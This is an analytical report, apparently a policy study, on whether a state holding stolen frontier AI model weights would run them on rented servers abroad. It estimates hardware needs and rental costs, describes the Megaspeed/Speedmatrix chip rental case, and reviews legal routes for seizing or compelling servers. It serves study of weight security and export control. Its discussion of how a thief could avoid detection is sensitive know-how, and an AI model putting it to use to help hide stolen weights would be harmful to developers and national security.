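# Counterintelligence risks of running stolen AI models on foreign servers

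## The argument, and what a thief needs to run a stolen model

A state that steals an advanced AI model needs computers to run it on. US export rules restrict sales of the best chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. A state with too few suitable chips at home can rent them in a third country over the internet, as companies do. Renting carries counterintelligence risks, meaning that other governments and their spy services could discover the operation, interfere with it or benefit from it. One argument is that these risks are serious enough to keep a careful state from renting at all.

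Four parties matter for judging that view. The thief is the state, company or group that holds the stolen model and decides where to run it. The victim state is the country whose company developed the model, which in most discussions is the United States. The host government is the government of the country where the rented servers are located, and the operator is the company that runs the data center or rents out its chips.

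### What the file contains, and what it lacks

The thief has a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Thieves want the weights because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which is running the model to produce outputs.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief needs only two things besides the weights: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is the easier of the two to get because it is a small amount of information, many engineers have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights. At OpenAI, for example, anyone with access to the code could see the technical details behind many company projects, according to people familiar with its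 practices cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

A model uses its weights again for every token (a word or a piece of a word) it produces. Reading them from disk each time would be far too slow for practical use, so the chips have to hold the whole file in their own fast memory. The minimum number of chips is therefore the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, divided by the memory of one chip and rounded up. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB. On chips with 80 GB of memory, 1,000 / 80 = 12.5, so the thief needs at least 13. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the thief needs two servers, with 1,280 GB in total. The thief needs the other 280 GB for the text the model is processing.

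| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips, at least | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

Outsiders cannot tell which row fits a given model, or whether 1 trillion is the right starting point, because developers of closed models do not publish their sizes. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the designs of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models as mostly opaque. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that developers commonly serve models at two or even four times compression, which leaves much uncertainty about their effective size. Under any of these assumptions, a thief needs at minimum a handful of servers,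 which are easy to rent and fairly easy to own.

The minimum hardware is enough for a small team of analysts. A thief who wants thousands of copies writing software or probing networks needs many more chips, and those chips become the main expense. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this point most clearly. It considers a case in which the computing used in training stays near the level of GPT-4 while the computing used in deployment grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which falls about fourfold each year, and leaves the thief to pay the far larger cost of inference. This scenario may not hold for every model, but where it does, a state short of chips gains little from stolen weights unless it can find computing elsewhere, which creates the temptation to rent servers abroad.

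### The steps of the argument

Stolen weights are most valuable while the theft is secret and nobody else has the file. A developer who suspects nothing leaves open the route the thief used, and may lose the next model the same way. The victim state does not retaliate or warn the people the thief might use the model against. Exclusivity matters because a rival with the same file has the same abilities. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that the real danger is the theft of models that a company uses internally and has not released, which would give a thief the most exclusive advantage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, estimates that theft by a key adversary could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

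This first step doesn't hold for every motive. Lohn (2026), testifying before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gave two purposes for Chinese theft of AI technology: to lift China's industry, and to subvert American markets and influence. A thief with the second purpose might be glad to see the model spread, since a good free model hurts companies that sell theirs. It would still want to deny the theft, but it would gain little from keeping the model to itself.

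The operator of a foreign server owns the building and the machines, and the host government has authority over the operator. Chips normally need a model's weights in readable form to compute with them, even if the file was encrypted on its way there, though some hardware can keep data encrypted during processing (confidential computing). *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting models in use, treats inference as a high-risk phase for weights even when their rightful owner runs them, because the work spreads over rented chips and shared data centers. The prompts are exposed along with the weights, and for a spy service they may be as sensitive as the model.

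The conclusion is that a careful state would run the stolen model at home or not at all. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely the various mishaps are and how much harm each would do.

### Four exposures

Compulsion is a legal order that makes an operator hand over data, grant access or cut off a customer. The host government can issue one, and so can the victim state if the operator has a parent company or business there. Losing the service overnight interrupts the thief's work, but that may be the lesser harm. An operator that complies in full also gives investigators account records, payment details and possibly the model file, which can expose the theft and serve as evidence.

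The victim state's intelligence services can get into the server or its traffic covertly, without a legal order. Once inside, they can examine the model and perhaps identify it by a model fingerprint, which is a trait or planted response that its developer recognises. The thief may not know it has been discovered, because a service that can read the thief's prompts has good reason to keep quiet and go on reading.

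Seizure is cruder than covert access. Police or other authorities take the machines or take control of them, which stops the thief's work and gives the authorities evidence they can show to a court or the press. Covert access rarely yields such evidence, because publishing it would reveal how the spies got in.

Re-theft occurs when another party, such as a dishonest employee of the operator, a criminal group or a third state, takes the weights from the first thief, who then loses exclusivity. Spy services do something similar to each other in fourth-party collection, where one service spies on another to obtain what it has collected. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, vendors with access to information, and direct physical access to the machines. RAND had developers in mind as the targets, but a thief who rents servers has the same weak points and does not control the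 building. RAND also warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil, and the same difficulty applies to a thief who rents there.

### The comparison with running it at home

None of this settles whether renting is a bad choice, because the alternative is not safe either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Insiders defect from home facilities too, and a model can give itself away through what its users do with it, wherever the chips stand. What counts is the difference, which one can write as follows. Let *G* be what the thief gains by running the model abroad over its best option at home (more chips, or the same chips sooner). For each exposure *i*,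 let *p*ᵢ be its probability abroad, *q*ᵢ its probability at home and *L*ᵢ the loss if it happens. Renting pays when

*G* > Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ

This formula is rough, since one event can cause several losses and some would then be counted twice, but it does show where people are likely to disagree. The risks of compulsion and seizure by foreign authorities nearly vanish at home, so for those two *q* is close to zero and the whole foreign risk counts. Covert access and re-theft can still happen at home, so only the increase in those risks counts. If the victim state already knows of the theft, much of the loss from discovery has happened before the thief rents any servers. A thief with no usable chips at home would otherwise leave the model unused, so *G* is the entire value of using it. Different kinds of thief will therefore reach different answers from the same risks.

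No published study seems to make the full argument, but parts of it appear in work on other questions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes a US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, that would have required data center providers to track and regularly report where in the world they placed advanced chips and closed model weights. American officials wrote it because they feared that a lawful copy abroad could reach China, which is the re-theft problem from the rightful owner's side. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists the theft of weights by a foreign actor among three emergencies for which the US government should plan. Wasil and colleagues expect such a theft to badly weaken the government's ability to respond. If they are right, a thief who puts its copy on a third country's server restores some of that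 ability.

### The record of thefts

As of November 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote this autumn that few cases are known of malicious actors taking weights at all. Her article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asking five American companies for data on every known attempt.

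RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is a Meta language model that leaked in 2023. The arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024. The Meta model spread openly online, which a state guarding an exclusive copy would try to prevent, so these leaks are poor evidence of how a state would behave.

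Other security incidents at OpenAI are not publicly known to have reached the model weights. Mezha.Media's *Хакер викрав секрети OpenAI, але компанія вирішила не розповідати про інцидент публічно* (2024) describes a break-in that OpenAI disclosed to its staff in April 2023. The hacker read an internal discussion forum but did not get into the systems where the company stores and trains its models, and executives believed he was a private individual. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a conference room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), the company had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot.

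Most accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, rather than theft of weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies said six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had copied abilities from American models this way, using millions of requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to extracted capabilities. China's government rejects the charge. Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, which its maker can run anywhere or even publish, so the counterintelligence problem hardly arises. It also gives a state a cheaper way to get part of what a theft would bring.

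The short list of cases is weak evidence that thefts have not happened, because an undetected theft followed by quiet use in the thief's own country would leave no public record. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five categories by resources, with well-funded state operations at the top. Eight of the 38 attack methods it studied were probably out of reach for the lower three categories and feasible for one or both of the upper two. Several of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

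The nearest parallel to a stolen model on a foreign server comes from cybercrime. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* article, relays an account by John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. Criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models there, at the victims' expense. One case involved a Chinese cyber-espionage group, so at least one such group has accepted the risk of running a model on machines it did not control. But nothing in the account suggests that the model was stolen, and an attacker loses little if someone discovers a model that anybody can download.

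### What indirect evidence can show

There is no direct case, so the probabilities and losses have to be estimated from similar ones. Wasil and colleagues faced the same problem and used scenario analysis, a method from emergency planning. They described plausible events and asked what a government could detect and do, without claiming to know how likely the events were. That method is reasonable here too, provided the conclusions drawn from each kind of evidence are no stronger than it supports.

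Market reports bear on *G* because they show what foreign computing is available, at what price, and whether customers from embargoed countries already rent it. But a company that trains an ordinary chatbot abroad has much less to hide than a thief, so its willingness to rent is only a loose guide to a thief's. Legal texts establish what a government may order an operator to do, but governments do not use every power they have, and an order is useless until someone suspects the right customer.

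Police and court records show what investigators got from servers that criminals thought were safe, so they help estimate the losses. They reveal almost nothing about how often criminal operations fail, because the successful ones left no file. Disclosed intelligence operations have a similar bias, and they become public only years later. They prove what an intelligence service could do at the time, which sets a minimum for what it can do now.

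Researchers can test narrower questions in the laboratory, such as whether an owner can recognise its model through a rented interface, but they choose the conditions and usually use smaller, openly available models. Government practice is perhaps the closest to a direct test of the third step, since states already decide which secrets may be kept on foreign machines. They base those decisions on cost, law and national pride as well as fear of spies, so a rule that keeps data at home does not by itself show how great the danger is abroad.

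## Market reports: what rented foreign compute offers

Until November 2026, US export rules controlled where a company could ship an advanced chip but mostly did not control who used it over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not import. This rented compute (chips that a customer uses remotely for a fee) had become a crucial workaround for Chinese developers of advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story. The US Commerce Department has since restricted the practice with an interim rule, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports, so the trade may have passed its peak. The rental trade is still the best guide to *G*, the thief's gain from running a model abroad rather than at home.

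### Who rents, and through whom

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has one of the largest known rentals. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, cites reports that ByteDance used the cloud company Aolani to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The project cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal. A small operator that grows this much around one customer has good reason to be loyal to that customer, but probably has little experience in keeping out foreign intelligence services.

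The committee also cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers. It describes Chinese firms as generally training their most advanced models on American chips abroad and using domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. Chinese firms therefore most want foreign chips for training, which stealing a trained model makes unnecessary.

The most detailed account of a single job comes from a 2025 Wall Street Journal story, retold in MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers*. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, holding 80 terabytes of training data in total. Their company had spent more than two months preparing the data and code. It rented about 300 Nvidia servers (some 2,400 chips, at eight per server) through a firm registered in Malaysia, because an earlier attempt through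 a Singapore subsidiary had drawn scrutiny. The engineers trained the model there and took its weights home. They avoided sending the data over a network, but the finished weights were on someone else's servers before they reached China.

Chinese firms also rent data center space closer to home, in Hong Kong. In *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, Jason Zhou of the consultancy Structure Research estimates that Chinese firms account for 90% of recent data center leasing deals in the city. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the companies taking space there, and Zhou says Chinese firms are very open to running inference there. Hong Kong is under Chinese rule, so a Chinese thief who rented there would face no foreign host government. The story does not establish which chips the firms use.

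### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought much of the equipment.

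The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian company YTL. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, describes how such deals allegedly worked. Alibaba first committed to becoming a customer. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money from investors and bought the chips, and a company such as YTL housed them. Alibaba and its own customers then used the machines remotely, and the data traveled by cable from Malaysia through Singapore to China.

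Company filings support part of this account. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* found that in June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix broke certain obligations, which gives it more protection than an ordinary cloud customer has. The claim would help if the operator went bankrupt but would do little against police or spies.

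Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, which cover 110 entries worth about $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries. Speedmatrix ordered 3,450 servers with H100 chips and 3,066 with the later H200, or about 52,000 chips at eight per server. Two entries from March 2025 record $3.64 billion from Apex for 1,055 systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At almost $3.5 million each, these systems are probably whole racks, which hold 72 chips in Nvidia's standard design, so the two entries may cover as many as 76,000 more chips. Reuters could not establish which orders the companies fulfilled or who ultimately used all the equipment.

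Coverage of Megaspeed mixes two accusations. One is that it gave Chinese companies remote use of its chips, which was largely lawful before November 2026, although US rules from 2023 restricted shipments of chips bought on Chinese firms' behalf. The other is that it diverted chips to China, which would break US export law. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* notes that the records Reuters saw neither show chips reaching China nor establish that Chinese companies used the machines remotely.

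According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents went with Singaporean officers to inspect the company's premises and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang. Yet the internal records include a July 2025 order from another supplier for 249 Blackwell systems, worth $804 million. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and the two departments announced no charges in their statement.

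On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not assert that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export rules. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of those rules. YTL calls the claims about its site speculative and unsubstantiated, and says it supplies space, power, cooling and connections, not computing.

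HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* reports that Singapore is continuing its own investigation and that US authorities suspect Huang of being a Chinese spy. China calls that accusation groundless, Reuters could not verify it, and Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025. The accusation matters to a thief choosing an operator because one with ties to the thief's own intelligence service would be much less likely to betray the thief. The same suspicion would also draw the attention of the victim state's investigators, so using a friendly operator may reduce the risk of betrayal but make detection more likely.

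Malaysia changed its position within two weeks. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November the trade minister saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, although his government was considering one that would make data centers disclose their operators and chips. After the US listing, the country's investment authority prepared to advise every data center not to house or serve the seven companies, according to Tan's *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* relays a Bloomberg report that a private landlord, the operator DayOne, is also ending an 18-megawatt Speedmatrix lease within 90 days. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, and American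 banks that lend to Bridge then tightened their loan terms.

The case partly supports the counterintelligence argument. The research firm Infrawatch found systems on YTL's network at the Johor site that carried Alibaba's name, including software for monitoring data center equipment, apparently without a court order or a spy inside the building. If a private firm can identify a customer this way, an intelligence service can probably do at least as well. The number of companies involved adds to the risk, because the landlord, the chip owner, the server supplier and the lenders each know something about the arrangement.

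But the case also shows that exposure can be slow and may reveal little. Megaspeed kept operating for more than two years after the Commerce Department began to investigate, and even with the internal records, Reuters could not identify all the users. Public reports do not indicate that investigators learned what models ran on the machines. Tenants also had warning before they lost their space. A thief with 90 days' notice could stop its work and remove its files, and so lose much less than in a sudden raid.

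### What it costs

Cloud companies usually charge per chip per hour. No such price seems to be public for these contracts, but the equipment orders allow a rough estimate. Speedmatrix ordered 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million, which is about $245,000 per server or $30,600 per chip. Its three other large H100 and H200 orders cost almost the same per chip. To recover that cost over four years (35,040 hours), an owner must charge about $0.87 per chip per hour, before electricity, the building, interest and idle time.

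Another clue comes from an Apex agreement worth $445 million for 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 H200 servers, so these may be the same machines. If the money paid for one year, Apex paid about $2.82 per chip-hour. If it paid for three years, the price was $0.94, which would barely cover the hardware. A price of $3 is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though it is an estimate and not a quotation. The annual cost is

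chips × hourly price × 8,760 hours

| Use | Chips | At $2 per hour | At $3 per hour | At $5 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model | 16 | $280,000 | $420,000 | $701,000 |
| Mass use | 10,000 | $175 million | $263 million | $438 million |

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs two servers with sixteen chips in total. These cost about $420,000 a year to rent at $3 per chip per hour, or about $490,000 to buy at Speedmatrix's prices. Either sum is trivial for a state. A thief who wants only one copy of the model for a team of analysts would save almost nothing by renting, and would take on all the risks of a foreign host. Such a thief would have reason to rent only if they could not get two servers at all, or needed them within days.

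Ten thousand chips could run 625 such copies, each handling many requests at once. That is enough for the large-scale use in which Ord expects inference to dominate the cost. Renting the chips would cost around $263 million a year, and buying them about $305 million, which is still a minor obstacle for a large state. Access is harder, because only a few operators can supply 10,000 chips together, and they know their biggest customers. ByteDance's Malaysian deployment is more than three times this size, so the market has supplied such quantities, but the press has reported every deal of that scale described here.

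Prices may also rise, because fewer new chips will arrive to compete with those already installed in the region. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia has told its Southeast Asian partners of a temporary halt in shipments.

### What a Chinese thief could use at home

How much a Chinese thief gains by renting foreign compute depends partly on the quality of Chinese chips. US officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The House committee notes that experts generally rate Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, as comparable to Nvidia's older H100. According to a less favourable July 2026 analysis by Goldman Sachs, summarised in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, domestic chips will make up more than half of China's AI chip shipments in 2026 but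 deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones. They also cost two to four times as much for the same computing.

Goldman also compared how many tokens the servers produce in a day, which is closer to what a thief cares about. Servers with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produced between a sixth and a third as many as servers with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. Assuming the same number of chips per server, a thief would need 30,000 to 60,000 Huawei chips to match 10,000 H800s, or 15% to 30% of the most Huawei could make in 2025. Matching 16 H800s would take 48 to 96. A state could get that many without anyone noticing. It could also get 30,000 to 60,000, but that would leave its own companies with noticeably fewer chips.

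China also has American chips that it bought lawfully. In January 2026 the US began to consider licences for H200 exports to China case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese firms. Approval does not guarantee delivery, and there seems to be no firm public count of arrivals. If only a tenth of them arrived, or about 40,000, a state that wanted 10,000 would need a quarter of the delivery. The licences require customer screening and controls on remote access, but Washington would struggle to enforce those conditions against the Chinese state inside China.

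Smuggled chips are harder to count because the public record consists mostly of detected shipments. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. At Speedmatrix's prices, that sum would buy between several hundred and about 3,000 chips, far too few to replace a national supply but enough to run dozens of copies of a stolen model. The range of smuggling estimates therefore matters little to a thief who needs a modest number of chips.

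Buildings and electricity are not the bottleneck in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity there, compared with an expected 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. Goldman found that customers were filling new Chinese sites more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were scarce.

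No published estimate seems to exist for the share of Chinese AI computing that firms access remotely. Power capacity gives a poor approximation. MSPoweruser put all of Southeast Asia at nearly 2,000 megawatts in 2025, about a twelfth of China's present capacity, and Chinese firms rented only part of it. But by Goldman's figures, a megawatt powering Nvidia chips does as much computing as roughly three to ten megawatts powering Chinese ones, so the remote share of useful computing could be several times larger than the remote share of power.

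The effects of the November rule give a better idea of the value of rented foreign compute. Reuters reported that the startup Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, which cannot keep up with demand.

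Rented compute has clearly been valuable to Chinese developers, but mostly for training new frontier models. For a Chinese intelligence service that already holds the weights, *G* is close to zero for a single copy. For mass use, it is roughly the loss from taking tens of thousands of domestic chips, or 10,000 American ones, away from companies that are already short. That loss grows if the service wants more than 10,000 chips or faster answers. Whether it outweighs the foreign exposures depends on how much the service values secrecy. The same calculation for Russia, Iran or North Korea would start from a much smaller domestic supply.

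### Why a company's trust is a weak guide to a thief's

Chinese companies have put their own models on foreign machines for years, so they evidently judged the risk of theft or spying acceptable. Their reasons for leaving now also suggest this. The people who spoke to Reuters linked the shift to domestic chips with the new US restrictions, and none of the companies is reported to have moved its work home for fear that a host would copy its models.

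However, some of these companies have little to lose from theft. Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. A spy who copied such a model from a Malaysian server would get it at most a few weeks before the public. ByteDance is a better test of whether companies accept the risk, because it has mostly kept its best models closed. It uses 36,000 chips in Malaysia. The reports do not establish that it trains its closed models there, but if it does, that suggests at least one large firm accepts the risk with a model it wants to keep to itself.

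A company that owns its model can also sue an operator who copies the weights, complain to the host government and explain to the press what it was doing, but a thief can't do any of this without admitting the theft. If the victim state discovers a company renting chips, the company loses access to them, as may now happen to Alibaba's subsidiary. A thief that is discovered may lose its secrecy as well.

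Unlike a company, an intelligence service can also demand chips from its own country's firms. ByteDance cannot order Alibaba to give up 10,000 H200s, but the Chinese state can probably obtain them from either. A company that steals a model without its government's help has no such power and may already rent chips abroad, which makes it more like an ordinary customer. For a firm with 36,000 chips in Malaysia, renting 16 more would add less than 0.05%, and the extra cost would be easy to overlook.

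## Legal texts: how a host government or the victim state can compel an operator

A friendly operator can protect a thief from a dishonest employee, but it cannot lawfully refuse a valid court order. How much an order harms the thief depends on who can issue it and how much of the thief's work the operator can access. The host government has the most power over the operator because its police can enter the building. The victim state has to ask the host for help unless it has legal or commercial leverage over the operator.

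### Orders from the host government

Malaysian police would probably not need a new law to search a server that held stolen weights. Under the Computer Crimes Act 1997, a magistrate can authorise a search for evidence of unauthorised access to a computer, and a police inspector can search without a warrant if waiting for one would probably defeat the purpose. The act also presumes that anyone who has custody of a program or data without authority gained unauthorised access to it, unless they prove otherwise. A prosecutor might therefore not have to reconstruct the break-in at an American developer, although the developer would have to confirm that the file was its own. No Malaysian court seems to have applied the presumption to a model.

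Under Malaysia's Criminal Procedure Code, police can order someone to produce a document or other item, and officers searching a site can demand access to computerised data, including passwords and decryption codes. A company that rents out whole servers can hand over the contract, the payment records, the IP addresses from which the customer logged in, and the machines themselves. It usually doesn't know the passwords to its customers' software, and it can't read the chips' memory if a customer uses confidential computing.

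When Singapore's police investigate an arrestable offence, they can inspect any computer they reasonably suspect was used in connection with it, without first going to court. They need the Public Prosecutor's permission to demand decryption keys.

The government of the United Arab Emirates may not need a legal order to compel an operator. In 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed was both the country's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, its leading AI company. A thief who rented servers from such a company would depend on the government's goodwill from the start.

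None of these powers requires the host government to tell the victim state what its police find. A host that values its trade with the thief's country might prefer to expel the customer quietly. It might also keep a copy of the weights obtained under a lawful warrant. This would be a second theft, and the thief would be poorly placed to object.

The Strategic Trade Act 2010, the law that Malaysian ministers cite most often, is a poorer fit. It requires permits to export goods and technology with military uses or to move them through Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, named this act as one of the country's existing controls, along with later trade ministry requirements for powerful AI chips of American origin. These controls apply when chips cross the border. A foreign customer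 who uses a chip over the internet moves no hardware, which is probably why, on 12 November, the trade minister saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix.

### What Malaysia will know about its data centers

On the same day, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced disclosure duties that would give the government information routinely, without a search. Operators would have to report, among other things, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs (the processors that run AI models) they import. Johari has since narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls, so operators would not have to declare Chinese chips.

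Neither figure would be enough to detect a single stolen model. Two servers with eight H100 chips each draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, roughly 0.1% of the 18-megawatt lease that Speedmatrix is losing. Customer names would help more, but Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that operators had not yet given his ministry details of their customers in China. The ministry intends to collect them on an ongoing basis. The Digital Ministry is drafting the data center bill and expects it to reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Until then, the government can ask for customer lists, but it is unclear what it could do if an operator refused.

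Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that the missing data was understandable because the state had never required operators to disclose customers and confidentiality agreements bind most of them. He said colocation operators, which supply the building and electricity for other companies' machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Such an operator can truthfully report its tenant's name without knowing who the tenant's customers are.

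Intrusive checks could frighten customers away from Malaysia's data centers, which made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved between January and September 2026. But the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules, and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A host under that pressure is unlikely to search every server for stolen models, though it would probably act if Washington identified one.

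### Requests from one government to another

The formal way for Washington to request evidence from a specific server in Malaysia is mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The two countries signed a treaty on this in 2006. An American prosecutor's request goes through the Justice Department to Malaysia's attorney general, who decides whether to accept it. Malaysian police or courts carry out accepted requests under Malaysian law.

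Malaysia's attorney general must refuse a request about conduct that Malaysian law does not treat as a crime, and can also refuse on grounds such as national security. The attorney general might refuse a request that described only a loss of trade secrets, since Malaysia protects those mainly through civil lawsuits. A request that described a computer break-in would be more likely to succeed.

The process is also slow. A panel that President Obama appointed in 2013 to review US surveillance found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil the requests it received. That figure is old and covers requests the United States received, not ones it sent, but a thief could do a great deal of work in a third of that time.

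The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, requires each member to be able to order the quick preservation of stored data for up to 90 days. Members can renew these orders. Each must also be able to order anyone in its territory to produce data under their control. When one member asks another to preserve data, the second must keep it for at least 60 days while the slower request for the content goes through. It usually cannot refuse merely because the conduct is not a crime under its own law.

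As of 2025, Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE had not joined the convention, though Malaysia's government had talked about joining. The United States is a member and can use these procedures with most European hosts. In Southeast Asia it has to rely on bilateral treaties and voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation can be quicker, as when American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together.

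A formal request also requires the victim state to open a criminal case and tell foreign officials some of what it knows, which could end any covert access it has to the server. A host government with ties to the thief might warn them.

### American orders to operators with American ties

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets US authorities demand data from an operator under US jurisdiction without asking the host government. A provider must preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever in the world it is stored. The act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In 2016, an appeals court agreed with Microsoft that an American warrant could not reach them.

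The act applies to providers that carry electronic communications and to those that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A cloud company that rents GPUs to the general public is clearly in the second group. A company that built its data center for a single large customer might argue that it does not serve the public. The provider must also have enough connection to the United States for a US court to have authority over it. If a foreign subsidiary holds the data, the court will ask whether the American parent can obtain them.

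Prosecutors need a warrant for the content of stored files, which requires probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. They can get basic account records on a lower standard. A judge can also forbid the provider to tell its customer, so a thief may keep working while investigators copy its records. That could make an American order worse for the thief than the 90 days' notice that Speedmatrix received from its landlord.

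The act gives a provider one special ground for objecting, which is that disclosure could break the law of a foreign government that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. By 2025 only the agreements with Britain and Australia were in force. A provider in Malaysia would have to rely on older doctrines about respect for foreign law, which give judges wide discretion.

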